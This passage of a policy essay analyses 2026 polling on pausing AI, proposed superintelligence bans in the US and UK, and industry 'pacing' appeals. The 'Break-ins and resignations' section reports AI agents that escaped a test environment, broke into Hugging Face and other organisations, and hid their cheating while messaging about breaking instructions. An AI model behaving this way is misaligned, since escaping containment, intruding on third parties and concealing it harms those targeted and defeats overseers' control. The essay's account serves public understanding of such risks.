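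Pollsters returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). It also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, from the Ukrainian site Irtafax. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled Americans from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the full results. Quinnipiac University published a poll shortly afterwards, summarised in *استطلاع*, from the Egyptian site El Balad. In Britain, Opinium polled adults in September for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

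| Poll | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, US | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce the risks; or carry on for large benefits | 48% pause, 31% carry on, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac, US | Pause powerful AI until its safety can be assessed; slow it for the same purpose; keep the present pace; go faster | 30% pause, 47% slow, 14% same pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC, US | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
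| Opinium, UK | Answers included pausing the most powerful AI until stronger safeguards exist, and stopping it altogether | 37% pause, 18% stop altogether |

In the United States, support for a pause was 48 per cent in a Public First poll and 30 per cent in a Quinnipiac poll. Only Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as an alternative. If the two samples were alike, the slowdown drew about 18 points from the pause, 12 from those who would have chosen to carry on, and 18 from the undecided. Other differences may have contributed. The polls were at least two weeks apart, and Public First's wording helped the pause by describing present AI as good enough. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference among 2,051 American adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September, who mostly wanted to slow AI development. Few wanted to stop it completely.

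The conditions attached to a halt matter as much as the alternatives offered. Across Opinium's two answers, 55 per cent of Britons wanted work on the most powerful systems to stop at least until safeguards improved. Only 18 per cent wanted it to stop altogether, which is closest to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, run alongside a new statement on superintelligence, combined such answers. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Both campaigners for a ban and companies that promise to prove their systems safe can cite that figure.

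Moderate regulation is more popular than any kind of halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. Opinium found that 69 per cent of British adults wanted more regulation and 6 per cent wanted less. The same person can want both regulation and a halt, so these figures do not show that people are choosing one over the other.

The pause also has support across parties. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured carrying on, so it is not a fringe view. However, nearly half of those voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some people evidently gave both answers or came close to it, and they would find a pause easier to support if China joined it.

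### The book, the statement and two bills

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They kept most of the 2023 demand and added a numerical limit, suggesting that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They still thought states should be ready to use force against a country that built superintelligence anyway.

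A month later the Future of Life Institute published a narrower statement, which far more politicians signed. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. They included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

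In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI took the idea to Parliament. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asked for a moratorium on superintelligence alone. He wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain could do this without "imposing sweeping regulations" on the rest of the industry. By July more than 125 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's coalition, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel.

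Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Both bills would ban superintelligence permanently and commit their governments to seeking an international ban, but they define superintelligence differently.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban "precursor" capabilities, which suggest that superintelligence is near. The precursors listed in Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* include resisting shutdown, breaking into protected infrastructure, helping to build weapons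 of mass destruction and greatly speeding up AI research.

The bill would also pause all training that uses at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, companies could modify models at or above that threshold only to remove banned capabilities or disable them. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to release advanced systems.

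ControlAI wrote Sobel's bill and had a text of it by May. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or bypass the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that was better than people at mathematics could therefore still be legal. Ministers would monitor suppliers of computing power and require developers to avoid improving certain AI skills, including cyberattack, manipulation and acquiring money. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life.

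### How much the demand has narrowed

In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted to stop all large training runs and shut down every large cluster of GPUs. Most campaigners now say they want to stop one kind of AI and leave the rest alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, writes that his demand "is not about AI in general", which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. This narrower demand is easier to defend in a legislature, because a member can vote to ban a machine that might overthrow the government without also voting against medical research.

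The bills are broader than the slogan. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twice the threshold in the American bill. The bill's pause would therefore cover every model that the 2023 open letter was meant to stop, and probably some weaker ones. It would last until the new department was ready, whereas the letter asked for a pause of six months.

ControlAI's text also covers existing work. It makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI with little human direction. It also presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever a company's work makes a model materially better at one of the listed skills. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk unreasonably, but an ordinary new model that was also better at hacking could bring its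 developer under suspicion. The summary of Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian critique, similarly states that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban, "by its sponsors’ own account".

Enforcement has changed more than scope. The 2023 demand included airstrikes, and neither bill contains anything similar. The Sanders and Casar bill relies on prison terms of up to 20 years, the closure of companies that break the law, export controls and agreements with other countries. The British bill uses prison, fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the destruction of forbidden models. Someone who rejected the 2023 demand because of the airstrikes could support either bill without contradiction.

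But a domestic law can't stop a foreign government, which was the problem the airstrike clause was meant to solve. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it, using their control over advanced chips and "credible deterrence". He does not specify what the coalition would do if deterrence failed. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that people who propose using force should say so openly. Miotti's vaguer wording gives opponents less to quote, but it leaves legislators unsure what they would be agreeing to.

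### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law. The American one was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders said he would reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

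The British government refused to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adds that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Backbenchers' bills rarely pass without the government's help. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, did not expect this one to get much further. Separately, the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October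 to call for restrictions on superintelligence, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

The objections had changed since 2023, when Jean-Pierre gave Doocy no practical reasons for rejecting a halt. In November the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 to ban superintelligence, and the mayor, Kerry Thomson, said she would veto it. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she accepts that AI carries risks but asks how the city would detect violations, what authority it has, and whether it would have to monitor people's private digital activity. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that nobody could enforce it yet. People on social media mocked the ordinance, but Thomson's objections were practical, and she offered to keep working with Rollo.

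### Slowing down instead of stopping

While legislators were proposing bans, people at AI companies asked for something milder. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which won wide support among the industry's employees, called on the US government to lead in building an international body to slow AI development. The progressive news site Common Dreams described the letter in September 2026.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should limit how fast their systems improve so that safety research could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depended on others.

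Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. He said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside the company, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

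Musk had signed the six-month letter in 2023, while Altman had criticised it, so Altman's position had changed more. But under pacing, Amodei wants laboratories to keep building stronger models more slowly, whereas the letter demanded a pause.

Pacing could still delay a dangerous system for longer than a temporary pause. In a hypothetical case where companies working at full speed would build such a system in two years, a six-month pause followed by a return to full speed would delay it by six months. Halving the pace from the start would delay it by two years. The delay depends on how much companies slow down and whether all of them do, and Amodei's appeal could not oblige any company to slow down.

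People who want a halt think a delay is useful only if somebody learns how to control superintelligence in that time. Miotti wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because the companies would still be heading for the same result. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the appeals "very, very welcome" in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), but said that they did not go far or fast enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", which is almost the same as the main demand of Yudkowsky's article.

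The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month letter, ended up between these positions. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed pacing and called on every country to adopt licensing, liability, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause serious harm. He reserved the word "halt" for the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Aguirre presented licensing and a halt as parts of one programme, although licensing was once the moderate alternative to a halt.

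### Which demand makes the other look extreme

Three and a half years of calls for a halt may have made pacing look moderate. Sanders and Sobel announced bans in the nine days before Amodei's essay, so readers could compare a slowdown with a prohibition backed by prison terms. Other moderates also made the comparison. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, then called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congressman Ro Khanna responded to the same week's events by asking for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

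Steinhauser's position predates the bill. On 2 September, the day before Sanders announced it, Steinhauser called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The ban gave him a chance to describe his own policy as measured, but it is unclear whether that won over anyone in Congress.

The comparison may also work against the halt. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, an essay Simon Lermen wrote before the appeals of 2026, calls this inverse effect the "reasonable moderate effect". On his account, the chief executives would be the reasonable moderates. Legislators who might have stopped AI development can now support pacing, feel that they have acted, and regard people like Krueger as unreasonable.

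The polls give Lermen some support. If the slowdown option in Quinnipiac's poll drew 18 points from the pause and 12 from carrying on, it drew more people who wanted to stop than people who wanted to continue. But this does not mean that anyone thought worse of a pause, because some respondents had probably always wanted a slowdown and chose the pause when it was the closest answer on offer. To test Lermen's idea, a pollster would have to tell half the respondents about Amodei's appeal and then ask everyone how extreme a halt sounds.

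The timing in Britain also counts against a strong version of his idea. Ministers rejected the ban on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have given them their excuse. Sanders introduced his bill after the essay, and Krueger used the publicity around it to ask for a moratorium. Unlike the moderates in the cave, who say that coordination is impossible, Amodei asks companies and governments to coordinate.

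Lermen's worry applies better to vaguer appeals. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI systems and urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions." Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should force it to. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. An executive can take credit for giving a warning without giving anything up, and someone like Fithian then has to explain why the warning is not enough.

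The pacing appeals may also have helped the case for a halt. The Jakarta Post's article argued that people could no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. Before Amodei and Altman publicly asked for a slower pace, a senator who heard that superintelligence might kill everyone could reply that the people building it did not act as though they believed that. Their appeals weakened that reply, and Sanders could use their warnings to support a ban they had not endorsed. He did so at the bill's launch, arguing that if company leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In this case the moderates made the radicals more credible, which differs from both the usual flank effect and Lermen's.

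### Break-ins and resignations

Much of this movement may have come from events rather than from how one demand compared with another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents had also tried to hide their cheating and had exchanged messages acknowledging that they were breaking their instructions. Yudkowsky had predicted systems that people could not control, and the companies themselves had now reported minor examples.

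Warnings from researchers followed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years.

Several people said these events had changed their minds or prompted them to act. The journalist Stephen Witt wrote that the break-ins had convinced him, and many people in the industry, that the world needs a pause. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his bill. The 70 British parliamentarians published their letter three days after Coxon's warning, and Miotti credited the warning with waking up lawmakers. These people had new evidence of the danger, so they did not need Yudkowsky's article to make a pause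 look reasonable.

But the incidents cannot explain the demands that came before them. Bannon and Rice signed the superintelligence statement nine months before the break-ins. Hunt asked for his moratorium in February, and ControlAI had written its bill by May. In March, Sanders (2026) proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. The bill's findings cite the six-month letter's call for a pause and the superintelligence statement's call for a prohibition as support for the moratorium.

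The most likely explanation is that the incidents drew attention to the issue when campaigners already had a bill and a list of sympathetic members ready. Sobel would probably have introduced much the same bill without the break-ins, but it would have received less attention. If ControlAI had not campaigned, worried MPs might have asked for a tougher version of ordinary regulation instead. None of this shows that the halt demand made moderate rules more acceptable, because the campaigners had prepared a ban.

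Support for moderate rules may have changed little. In May, before the break-ins, King's College London found that two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In September, 69 per cent told Opinium they wanted more regulation. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results show no sign of a surge in support. Fear did grow, at least in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed September's warnings.

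### The White House and binding limits

The American government moved least. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, which Trump regards as a prize. Vice President J.D. Vance took a different tone, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop," but the administration did not propose a law requiring them to stop.

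The administration also opposed much milder rules. In February the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Even if calls for a halt make transparency rules look mild by contrast, the White House still opposed this one.

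Six days after Sanders introduced the ban, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside reviews of the companies' models, but nobody can enforce it in court. An administration under pressure to ban something might well offer moderates a concession, which would be a positive flank effect. But the break-ins and the companies' own appeals also gave Trump reason to act, and he conceded very little. The Biden administration had also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July 2023, when far fewer politicians were calling for a ban.

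The result was similar in Britain. At about the time Sobel introduced his bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch", which would let ministers halt a runaway AI system as a last resort. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes both proposals. The government rejected both, even though Clement-Jones's was modest compared with a permanent ban with life sentences.

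Congress may be more receptive from January. In the November elections, Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

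In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin doubts that a strong AI bill could get enough votes to pass over the president's objections at the current level of public concern. He thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches might get enough. Congress could then pass moderate rules in the same session in which Sanders reintroduces the ban.
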